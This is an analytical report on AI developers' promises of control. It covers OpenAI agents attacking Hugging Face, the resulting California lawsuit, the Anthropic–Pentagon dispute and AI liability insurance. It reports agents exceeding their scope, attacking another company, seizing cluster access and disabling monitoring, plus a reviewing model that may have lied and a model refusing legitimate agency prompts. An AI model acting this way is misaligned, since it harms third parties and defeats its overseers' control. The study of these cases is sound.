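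OpenAI's most useful monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, covered many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding work, but they were not running on these tests. If OpenAI had said "We monitor our models," the statement would have been mostly true, but false for the tests where monitoring mattered most.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. California says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. In its published account, OpenAI says instead that its own security alert on 19 July started an investigation, that staff linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day, and that OpenAI then notified the company. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI also said that its security team had found the activity internally, but it acknowledged that Hugging Face had already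 detected and stopped it.

The two versions might be partly compatible, since OpenAI could have heard about the attack before it realized its own agents were responsible. In both versions, OpenAI went about a week without knowing that its agents had broken into another company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) treats this as one of the main findings. During that week, OpenAI could not have kept a promise to report such an attack immediately.

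California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to its investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times and had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, about a third. The public knows of this admission only through the state's account. "Lost control" could cover anything from a forbidden web search to an attack on a hospital. It is also hard to tell from the count how often control fails without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran.

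On 28 July, after the attack, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behavior by other models or agents. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) took this as presenting the attack as an isolated event. California alleges that OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks, including some on foreign government databases of health information. OpenAI may have honestly reported what it found in a week of looking, but its assurance was weak evidence that there had been no similar behavior, because the company had just overlooked an attack by hundreds of its own agents.

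The table separates what California alleges, what OpenAI admits or says, and what the outside investigators found.

| | California alleges | OpenAI admits or says | Wijk and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack | Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Its agents did it, and no human directed them | About 700 agents took part |
| Warning signs | OpenAI ignored or missed them for weeks | Some early signals should have led to an earlier response | Did not assess OpenAI's response |
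| Discovery | Hugging Face told OpenAI | OpenAI's own alert led to the discovery | Did not assess |
| Earlier assurances | They were misleading | It takes the problem seriously, and every major laboratory has it | Did not assess |

### Deception without bad intent

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November under two California laws. The public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under that law, a statement that is likely to deceive the public can count as fraudulent even if its maker did not intend to deceive. A company that said its sandboxes were secure, and believed it, could therefore be liable if it lacked the control it claimed.

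California alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, broke its own internal policies and put growth ahead of safety, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". Proving this would show that OpenAI did not try hard enough to keep its word. But the state can probably show that the assurances were deceptive without proving all of these allegations.

The deception theory is useful even against a developer that cannot gain more control over its models. The developer still decides what it says, so a fine for overstating its control can work. Such fines would also weaken the incentive, seen in peace talks, to claim strong control before a breach and weak control after it.

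OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own, which supports his claim. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of carelessness, because a failure that happens to every developer is weaker evidence that any one of them was careless. It does not answer the charge of deception well, because if the whole industry knew that its control was partial, OpenAI had less excuse for assuring the public that its tests were secure.

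A better objection is that such suits may lead companies to disclose less, since their disclosures can be used against them in court. Bonta's complaint, for example, cites OpenAI's own October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce this problem, because staying silent would also break the law.

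California's newer AI law, SB 53, prohibits large developers from making misleading statements about whether they follow their safety frameworks. But it defines the catastrophic risks those frameworks must address as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Fortune (2026). The attack on Hugging Face caused far less harm than that, which may be why Bonta turned to older and broader laws.

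He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the nuisance, repay money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the practices, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. Counting 80 losses of control against both defendants would bring it to $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size, while counting a million people who had each seen a misleading statement would bring it to $5 billion. Hugging Face's chief executive has separately asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build defenses against such attacks, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

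A court order could matter more than the money. If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor every test, the company could not rewrite that duty the way it can rewrite its safety framework. An order never to lose control of an agent again would be much harder to obey, and OpenAI might have to stop testing its strongest models to be sure of complying.

No court has ruled on any of this. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta described the case in his newsletter on 22 November, when it was less than a week old.

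Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the office's allegation that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, and sent little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the allegation is true, it should lower trust in OpenAI's intentions more than the attack does, because answering a subpoena does not require control over any model.

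### The outside investigation

OpenAI let a small outside team study the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in total.

OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general terms of the arrangement. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

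The agreement excluded most questions about the company. The investigators did not assess its safeguards, its response to the attack or its planned fixes, or ask how training had produced the behavior or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They also could not cover the week after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Platformer noted that OpenAI has said very little about what happened after that.

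Readers on the forum LessWrong criticized these terms in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One reader thought the team was far too small and its scope far too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could remove what it disliked and turn the investigators away next time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself had called for more thorough inquiries into root causes, which might take weeks or months.

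The outside investigators checking OpenAI's control of its agents also had to rely partly on an AI agent that they did not fully control. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them extremely long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Agents running on that same model had joined the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

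In their defense, Wijk and colleagues admitted that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but said they stood by their conclusions. They also said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where noted. These terms were somewhat better than those of an earlier review for OpenAI, when a nondisclosure agreement required METR (2025) to submit its post for the company's approval.

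The defense is fairly persuasive about the published material. The report contains much that embarrasses OpenAI, including evidence that agents knew the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway. A company that used its right to redact mainly to protect its reputation would probably have removed that evidence first. The investigation's narrow scope seems a more serious problem than the redactions, because readers can't tell what the investigators would have found elsewhere.

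Suppose a promisee thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has a serious hidden problem. An inquiry with access to everything would find it 80% of the time, so if the inquiry finds nothing, the chance falls to about 17%. With access to only a quarter of the places to look, the inquiry would find the problem 20% of the time, and finding nothing would lower the chance only to about 44%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a developer should not get much credit for a clean report whose scope it chose.

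The scope also determined which kind of trust the inquiry could support. The investigators studied the agents, so their report helps outsiders judge how much control OpenAI had. It contains little evidence of how hard OpenAI had tried, which the inspectors in the peace agreement example were there to establish. Outsiders have mostly OpenAI's own account of its efforts. The lawsuit may produce more evidence, since each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other before a trial. Common Dreams reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have called for a federal agency to investigate AI companies. Such an agency would not depend on companies inviting it back.

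### What OpenAI has promised since

In July, OpenAI promised to publish a technical report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and it kept that promise on 26 August. The report's admissions make it better evidence of good faith than a purely flattering report would have been.

OpenAI's larger promises are mostly about conduct. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. It is building more isolated sandboxes and tightening limits on internet access. It is also training agents to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them. Whether that training works will depend on how the models respond to it.

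OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who must respond to a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. These rules may matter as much as the new technology, because on 27 June the alert worked but people decided the test could continue.

According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI reached this conclusion after studying the attack and improving its monitor to recognize the same kinds of behavior, so it is better evidence that OpenAI could stop a repeat of this attack than that it could stop a new kind. The October finding that agents could disable monitoring is another reason for caution, because a promise to monitor is less credible if agents can switch the monitors off.

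Outsiders could check some of OpenAI's promises without understanding its models. Under the White House Accord, OpenAI has agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December. The auditor could start by comparing a list of every test OpenAI has run since August with a list of the tests its monitors covered.

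## The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

While OpenAI lost control of agents on its own computers, Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) concerned a model on the customer's computers, where Anthropic could neither monitor nor change it. Anthropic wanted assurance that the Pentagon would not use Claude in two particular ways, and the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to assure it that the company would not interfere with any lawful use.

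### What the contract allowed

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of which both sides agreed on. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those prohibitions were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then an agreement worth up to $200 million.

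In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its reasons were partly about control. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do, and that surveillance with Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, so limiting Claude to lawful uses would not be enough.

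On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei, who had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

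### Why the Pentagon called Anthropic a risk

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also said Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations. He later traced that demand to a December 2025 meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

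The government dropped its concern about a remote shutdown during the lawsuit. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the model is on the Pentagon's systems, or see what users ask it. A delivered model does not change. To replace it, Anthropic must train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. On 17 March Michael still called it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern"; they now feared that Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" update.

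This is a better argument, because whoever trains a model can shape its behavior in ways that tests may miss. But any AI supplier could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other models. It said Anthropic differed in "trust". In the terms used earlier, the Pentagon accepted that Anthropic had about as much control over its models as its rivals had over theirs, but doubted Anthropic's intentions.

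Whether an open refusal is good evidence of bad intentions depends on how a saboteur would behave. A company that gives up a large contract over two limits clearly cares about them, so it has a motive for sabotage that an indifferent rival lacks. But a company planning to hide something in its models would have good reason to sign quietly. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 2% of suppliers would sabotage a model, and a quarter of honest suppliers would openly refuse the Pentagon's terms. If 60% of saboteurs would also refuse openly, a refusal raises the chance of sabotage to nearly 5%. If only 10% would, it lowers the chance to below 1%. The Pentagon's memo did not explain why something like the first case was more plausible than the second.

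The Pentagon's conduct also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Yet the government later told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. If Michael believed that, a contract would have given him little protection.

### Two laws and two courts

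Press reports in August 2026 that a judge had found the designation unlawful were correct but incomplete. Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

Lin ruled on the older law on 27 August, after temporarily blocking the measures in March. That law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that the law is aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by stubbornly insisting on contract terms in public. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude and said it could still choose its supplier.

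The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation under this law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. On 25 September, the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion,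 according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The rulings concern different statutes, so they do not formally contradict each other. But Lin looked for a concrete reason to believe that Anthropic would commit sabotage and found none, while Katsas concluded that the fear was reasonable. A supplier can do little to satisfy Katsas's standard, because even one that has never interfered with a model may fail to persuade a suspicious customer that it never will.

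Katsas had raised a different worry at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes him as saying that "the model is still unpredictable". This control problem applies to every supplier's models and is close to Amodei's reason for not wanting Claude to fight autonomously.

MeriTalk reported in April that the split meant Anthropic could not work on Pentagon contracts but could still supply other agencies, and that contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work. The later rulings changed this little. After Lin's August decision, Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

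On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November.

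### Who could keep each promise, and who would notice a breach

The arguments in court ran together several promises that depend on different people.

| Promise | Who could keep it | Who would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will not alter or switch off a delivered model | Anthropic, which has no means of breaking it | The Pentagon, immediately in the case of a shutdown |
| Anthropic will not hide anything harmful in a new version | Anthropic, during training | The Pentagon, if its tests happen to trigger the behavior |
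| Claude will do what lawful users ask | Anthropic only in part, since the result depends on how training turns out | Users, who see a refusal but not its cause |
| The Pentagon will not use Claude for the two prohibited purposes | The Pentagon | The Pentagon and its contractors |

Anthropic's promise not to interfere with a delivered model is about as credible as a promise can be. Schelling advised limiting one's own future choices, and a supplier with no access has done so. The Pentagon needs to trust only the engineers who can confirm that no connection exists, not Anthropic's intentions. The promise about new versions is weaker, but the Pentagon decides when to install them and can keep the old model if it distrusts an update.

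The Pentagon's promise to respect Anthropic's limits was the hardest to check. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. The best evidence of a breach by the Pentagon would therefore be on the Pentagon's own computers.

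Suppose a customer would gain 10 from a prohibited use and lose 100 if the supplier left. The threat of leaving deters the customer only if the chance of discovery is above 10%. If the supplier cannot observe violations and relies on leaks that reveal one in 20, the threat is too weak. It is weaker still if the customer can easily switch, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. If the customer would lose only 15 without Anthropic, the chance of discovery would have to be above two thirds. This calculation leaves out the law and the many officials who would obey the contract anyway, but those restraints do not come from the supplier.

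A supplier in this position can learn about misuse mainly by asking, and the Pentagon treated a question from an Anthropic executive as evidence of hostility. In June 2026 Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He said such a use would not have crossed either of the company's two limits.

Without access to the military network, Anthropic also cannot repair the copy of its model there if it discovers a dangerous flaw through its commercial customers. It can make promises about its own conduct, that it will warn the Pentagon and train a replacement, but the flawed model keeps running until the Pentagon tests and installs the new one. Promising that the delivered model will stay free of serious faults would commit Anthropic to something it can no longer influence.

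Giving Anthropic full access would solve these problems but bring back the one that Michael's memo began with. The Pentagon could instead separate the power to watch a model from the power to stop it, by letting a supplier read the risk scores but not change anything. Since even the scores might reveal secrets, it could give them to a government inspector with the right clearance, who would report violations. The supplier would then have to trust the inspector, but that is easier than trusting the office whose conduct is in question.

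### Refusals built in by training

Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so Claude could decline a request on a military network without anyone at Anthropic making a decision at that moment. Eisenhower's advance orders similarly let his commanders act without a new decision from him. Anthropic could truthfully say that it never interferes with an operation even if Claude refused to continue with one, but this distinction would not help a commander who was waiting for an answer.

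In a similar but much less dramatic incident in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence. The government's lawyers still cited the episode repeatedly as a reason for distrust.

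A refusal looks the same to the user whether the supplier openly intended it, caused it by clumsy training or secretly planted it. Testing is much better at finding common refusals than rare ones. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 typical requests has a 90% chance of missing the problem. A 95% chance of finding it requires about 30,000 requests, even if the test resembles real operations.

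The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause would have permitted it to use Claude in any lawful way. A supplier can easily grant that permission, since it only has to give up its right to object. But Katsas described the danger as a model that could not perform functions the Pentagon considers "contractually authorized and necessary". To remove that danger, Anthropic would have to promise that Claude will perform them, and no developer can confidently promise that about a model that sometimes refuses harmless requests.

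Unlike contractual limits, trained refusals can work even when the supplier cannot see how the model is used. But they may fail if a user describes a prohibited task as something else or splits it into innocent-looking parts, and training does not perfectly determine a model's behavior. A supplier could make trained refusals less threatening to the customer by listing in advance what it has trained the model to refuse and estimating how often the model will refuse other things by mistake. The customer could check the list before installing the model and reject the model if the refusals were unacceptable. After that, a listed refusal would not be a sign of bad faith, though a cluster of unlisted ones would deserve an investigation.

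### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth had ordered in January that every contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" language, so OpenAI presumably accepted it. OpenAI and the Pentagon also reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei called it "safety theater" and said that much of what they were saying about the issue was lies. He was writing about a rival that had just won business from his company, so his opinion is weak evidence about how well the layer works. Employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief supporting Anthropic's challenge in the appeals court.

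A lawful-use clause gives the supplier almost nothing to enforce. It forbids the Pentagon only what the law already forbids, and the limit changes if the government changes the law or interprets it more loosely. The argument for the clause is that the government, not the supplier, should decide how the military uses the model. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, for the America First Policy Institute, objects to the "operational uncertainty" created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Elected officials have a better claim than Amodei to decide how the military fights. But he could still decline to sell Claude for a task he thought it would do badly, as a manufacturer might decline to sell a truck engine for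 use in an aircraft.

The value of OpenAI's safety layer depends on who operates it. If the Pentagon runs it and can switch it off, it restrains only users whom the Pentagon already wants to restrain. If OpenAI runs it and can block requests, OpenAI could enforce limits that Anthropic could only write into a contract. OpenAI could also interrupt a military operation, a power that Michael's memo wrongly attributed to Anthropic.

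## Liability, warranties and insurance for what a model does

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on the day their grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for a partial refund within a week. The airline refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to in its answer, excluded claims made after the trip.

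Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims and decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

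Because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, Rivers had to decide whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot's statements accurate. He did not ask whether the airline could have controlled what the chatbot wrote. Air Canada told him nothing about how the chatbot worked, and he inferred a lack of care from little more than the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it. A company that could prove it had tested its chatbot on thousands of questions might have a better defense. Air Canada also claimed that its contract terms protected it, but it never produced them, so the decision does not settle how far a well-drafted disclaimer could protect a company.

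The airline had to pay for an answer it did not intend to give, although the tribunal hears claims of only up to $5,000, according to the law firm Lerners LLP, and its decisions do not bind the courts. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) considers the ruling an incremental step beyond earlier cases, which concerned automated tools that followed a fixed program.

### Paying for a breach instead of preventing it

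A developer can also agree in advance to pay when its agents misbehave. In the running example, the promise holds with probability 0.76, and the promisee declines the deal because it expects to lose 2. If the promisee is certain to receive 15 after a breach, its loss from the breach falls from 40 to 25, and its expected gain from the deal is 0.76 × 10 − 0.24 × 25 = 1.6. It therefore accepts, even though the agents misbehave as often as before.

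The promisee now has to judge whether it will be paid. If it thinks it would collect the 15 only half the time, it expects to lose 0.2 and declines again.

The developer can pass this risk to an insurer for a fixed premium. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the premium. The insurer multiplies the probability of a loss by its likely size and by how much the customer uses AI. It then adjusts for the system, the industry and the risk that many customers fail at the same time, and divides by one minus its profit margin. The table applies a simple version of the formula to the example, with a 20% margin and no adjustments.

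| Payment after a breach | Promisee's expected gain | Premium if the promise holds 76% of the time | Premium if it holds 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 15 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 7.6 | 12.0 | 2.5 |

An offer to pay is therefore much cheaper for a developer with good control over its models. A developer that exaggerates its control and backs the claim with money will pay for the exaggeration through premiums or compensation, whereas moderate leaders in a peace process can exaggerate their control over extremists without immediate penalty.

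### What suppliers and insurers will pay for

Business software suppliers commonly disclaim any warranty that their products are free of errors, and cap their liability at roughly a year's fees. Under such a cap, a customer that pays $100,000 a year and loses $2 million of data to a faulty agent would recover at most 5% of its loss. Some AI suppliers accept more liability for copyright. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) cites Microsoft's 2023 commitment to cover customers' costs if a rights holder sues them over the output of its generative AI. This protects a publisher against copyright claims but doesn't help a company whose agent has deleted its records. A warranty also protects only the customer who has the contract. Anyone else who is harmed must rely on the general law, as California does in its suit over the Hugging Face attack.

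Suppliers can make a stronger promise if an insurer backs it. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI models since 2018. In one example from its *Frequently Asked Questions*, a supplier guarantees that its model will catch every fraudulent transaction, and Munich Re covers the losses when the model misses one. Unlike Moffatt, who had to show that the airline was at fault, this customer only has to show that the model missed a fraud.

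*Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reports that the two insurers began offering AI suppliers up to €15 million of cover in February 2026. The policy pays when a model misses an accuracy target that the supplier has guaranteed to its customer. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting gave three examples: valuing property within 10% of the sale price, detecting 95% of manufacturing defects, and identifying 98% of fraudulent transactions. Each target allows a stated amount of error. If a bank's customers suffer 10,000 frauds, for example, the model can miss 200 of them before the insurer owes anything.

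The insurers set each price individually. Munich Re bases the price on the model's quality and the stability of its performance, and Mosaic requires past data that compare the model's predictions with what happened. A fraud detector can supply such data because it answers one kind of question and its answers can later be checked. An agent with access to a company's email, files and bank account can fail in ways that nobody listed beforehand, which makes an accuracy target much harder to write.

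The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup in San Francisco, uses tests to make up for the missing claims history. It writes a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and companies that meet it can get insurance. To be certified, they must pass tests that auditors repeat every quarter. Trout and colleagues explain how insurers can set prices using trials under ordinary conditions to estimate how often an agent fails, and deliberate attacks to estimate how bad a failure could be. They expect claims records to become outdated too quickly to replace such tests, because agents are changing so fast.

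ElevenLabs, whose customers run more than three million AI voice agents, was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. Even if an agent passed all 5,000 tests, the result would show with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 0.06% of the time. If three million agents each handled one conversation at that rate, about 1,800 would fail. An insurer can use that figure because it needs to know only roughly how many claims to expect.

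AIUC sets the standard and sells the insurance, an arrangement that Zeltser reports has been criticized for creating conflicts of interest. He compares it to the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that lax certification would hurt AIUC itself, because it would bear losses on the agents it certified. The strength of that reply depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears, and ElevenLabs says "leading insurers" underwrite its cover. Zeltser also advises buyers to check which agent, tools and model versions an audit covered, since a certificate for one version is weak evidence about the next.

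Other specialist insurers have entered the market. Armilla, a startup working with Lloyd's of London, offers a performance guarantee for AI suppliers and a separate liability policy for companies that use AI, according to GARP (2025). Trout and colleagues put the highest limit on a dedicated AI policy at $50 million, a tenth or even a hundredth of what the largest corporate users will need. They also describe the policies as expensive and often narrow in coverage.

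Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from ordinary policies that do not mention such agents. For example, a company whose agent leaks customer data may be able to claim under its cyber policy, even though the insurer never priced that risk.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced a clause that lets insurers remove generative AI from general liability cover. Several large insurers have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. Some cyber insurers, however, have confirmed that they cover AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). A promisee that relies on a supplier's insurance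 therefore needs to read the policy, because two suppliers with liability insurance may offer very different protection.

### When the promisor cannot pay

A promise to pay is worth no more than the promisor's assets and insurance. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls parties "judgment proof" if they cannot pay in full what a court finds they owe. Such parties leave their victims partly uncompensated and have too little reason to be careful.

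Suppose a company has $100 million and its agents have a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. It could halve that chance for $2 million a year. This would prevent an average of $5 million in harm a year, so the precaution is worthwhile for society. But the company can lose only its $100 million, so the precaution would save it an average of just $500,000 a year, and the company would not buy it.

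The liability rule affects how much a company must have to lose before it will buy the precaution. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, so the company in the example would buy the precaution only if it had more than $400 million to lose. If the law makes only careless companies pay, $200 million is enough, because buying the precaution frees the company from liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability for some AI harms, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. It also recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, which would help when a company could not otherwise pay.

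Shavell (2005) compared compulsory insurance with a requirement to hold a minimum level of assets. Insurance for the full $1 billion would cost the company in the example about $10 million a year before the insurer's margin, or about $5 million if it took the precaution. The company would therefore have reason to spend $2 million on the precaution, provided the insurer could verify that it had done so. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company has little reason to insure against a debt it could never pay.

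In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers could cover for one company. He concluded that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but that many AI startups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Those doubts are already out of date, since Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June. But market value is not cash, and a disaster that led to huge claims could also destroy much of that value. No developer could pay for the largest harms. Many experts fear that AI could help someone cause a pandemic, and Trout and colleagues put the direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at more than $10 trillion.

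Money also cannot repair every loss. If compensation can cover only 5 of the 40 that the promisee stands to lose, the promisee still expects to lose 0.8 and should refuse the deal, however rich the developer is. Money cannot undo deaths, and human extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid. Trout nevertheless thinks insurance could help indirectly, because precautions against smaller disasters may also make the largest ones less likely.

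### One model, many losses

An insurer relies on its customers' losses falling at different times. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year, can expect to pay about $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never have to pay more than $200 million. If the customers all use the same model and their losses come from a single flaw that harms them all at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $10 billion and otherwise pays nothing. Its average annual payout is the same, but it now needs access to $10 billion.

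AI agents are more likely than most insured risks to cause many losses at once. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the models that businesses build on. Munich Re's *aiSure* describes AI errors as systematic, meaning that a model repeats a mistake until someone finds and corrects it. Many companies keep a rival's model as a backup. This helps if their main model stops working, but if the model keeps running and works badly, the backup helps only if they notice.

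Insurers have responded with low coverage limits and clauses that exclude failures of the underlying model. Trout and colleagues call these exclusions the most workable approach for now. But the exclusions remove coverage for the failures that customers are least able to prevent. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model can insure against its own mistakes in setting up the agent, but not against failures caused by the developer's lack of control over the model.

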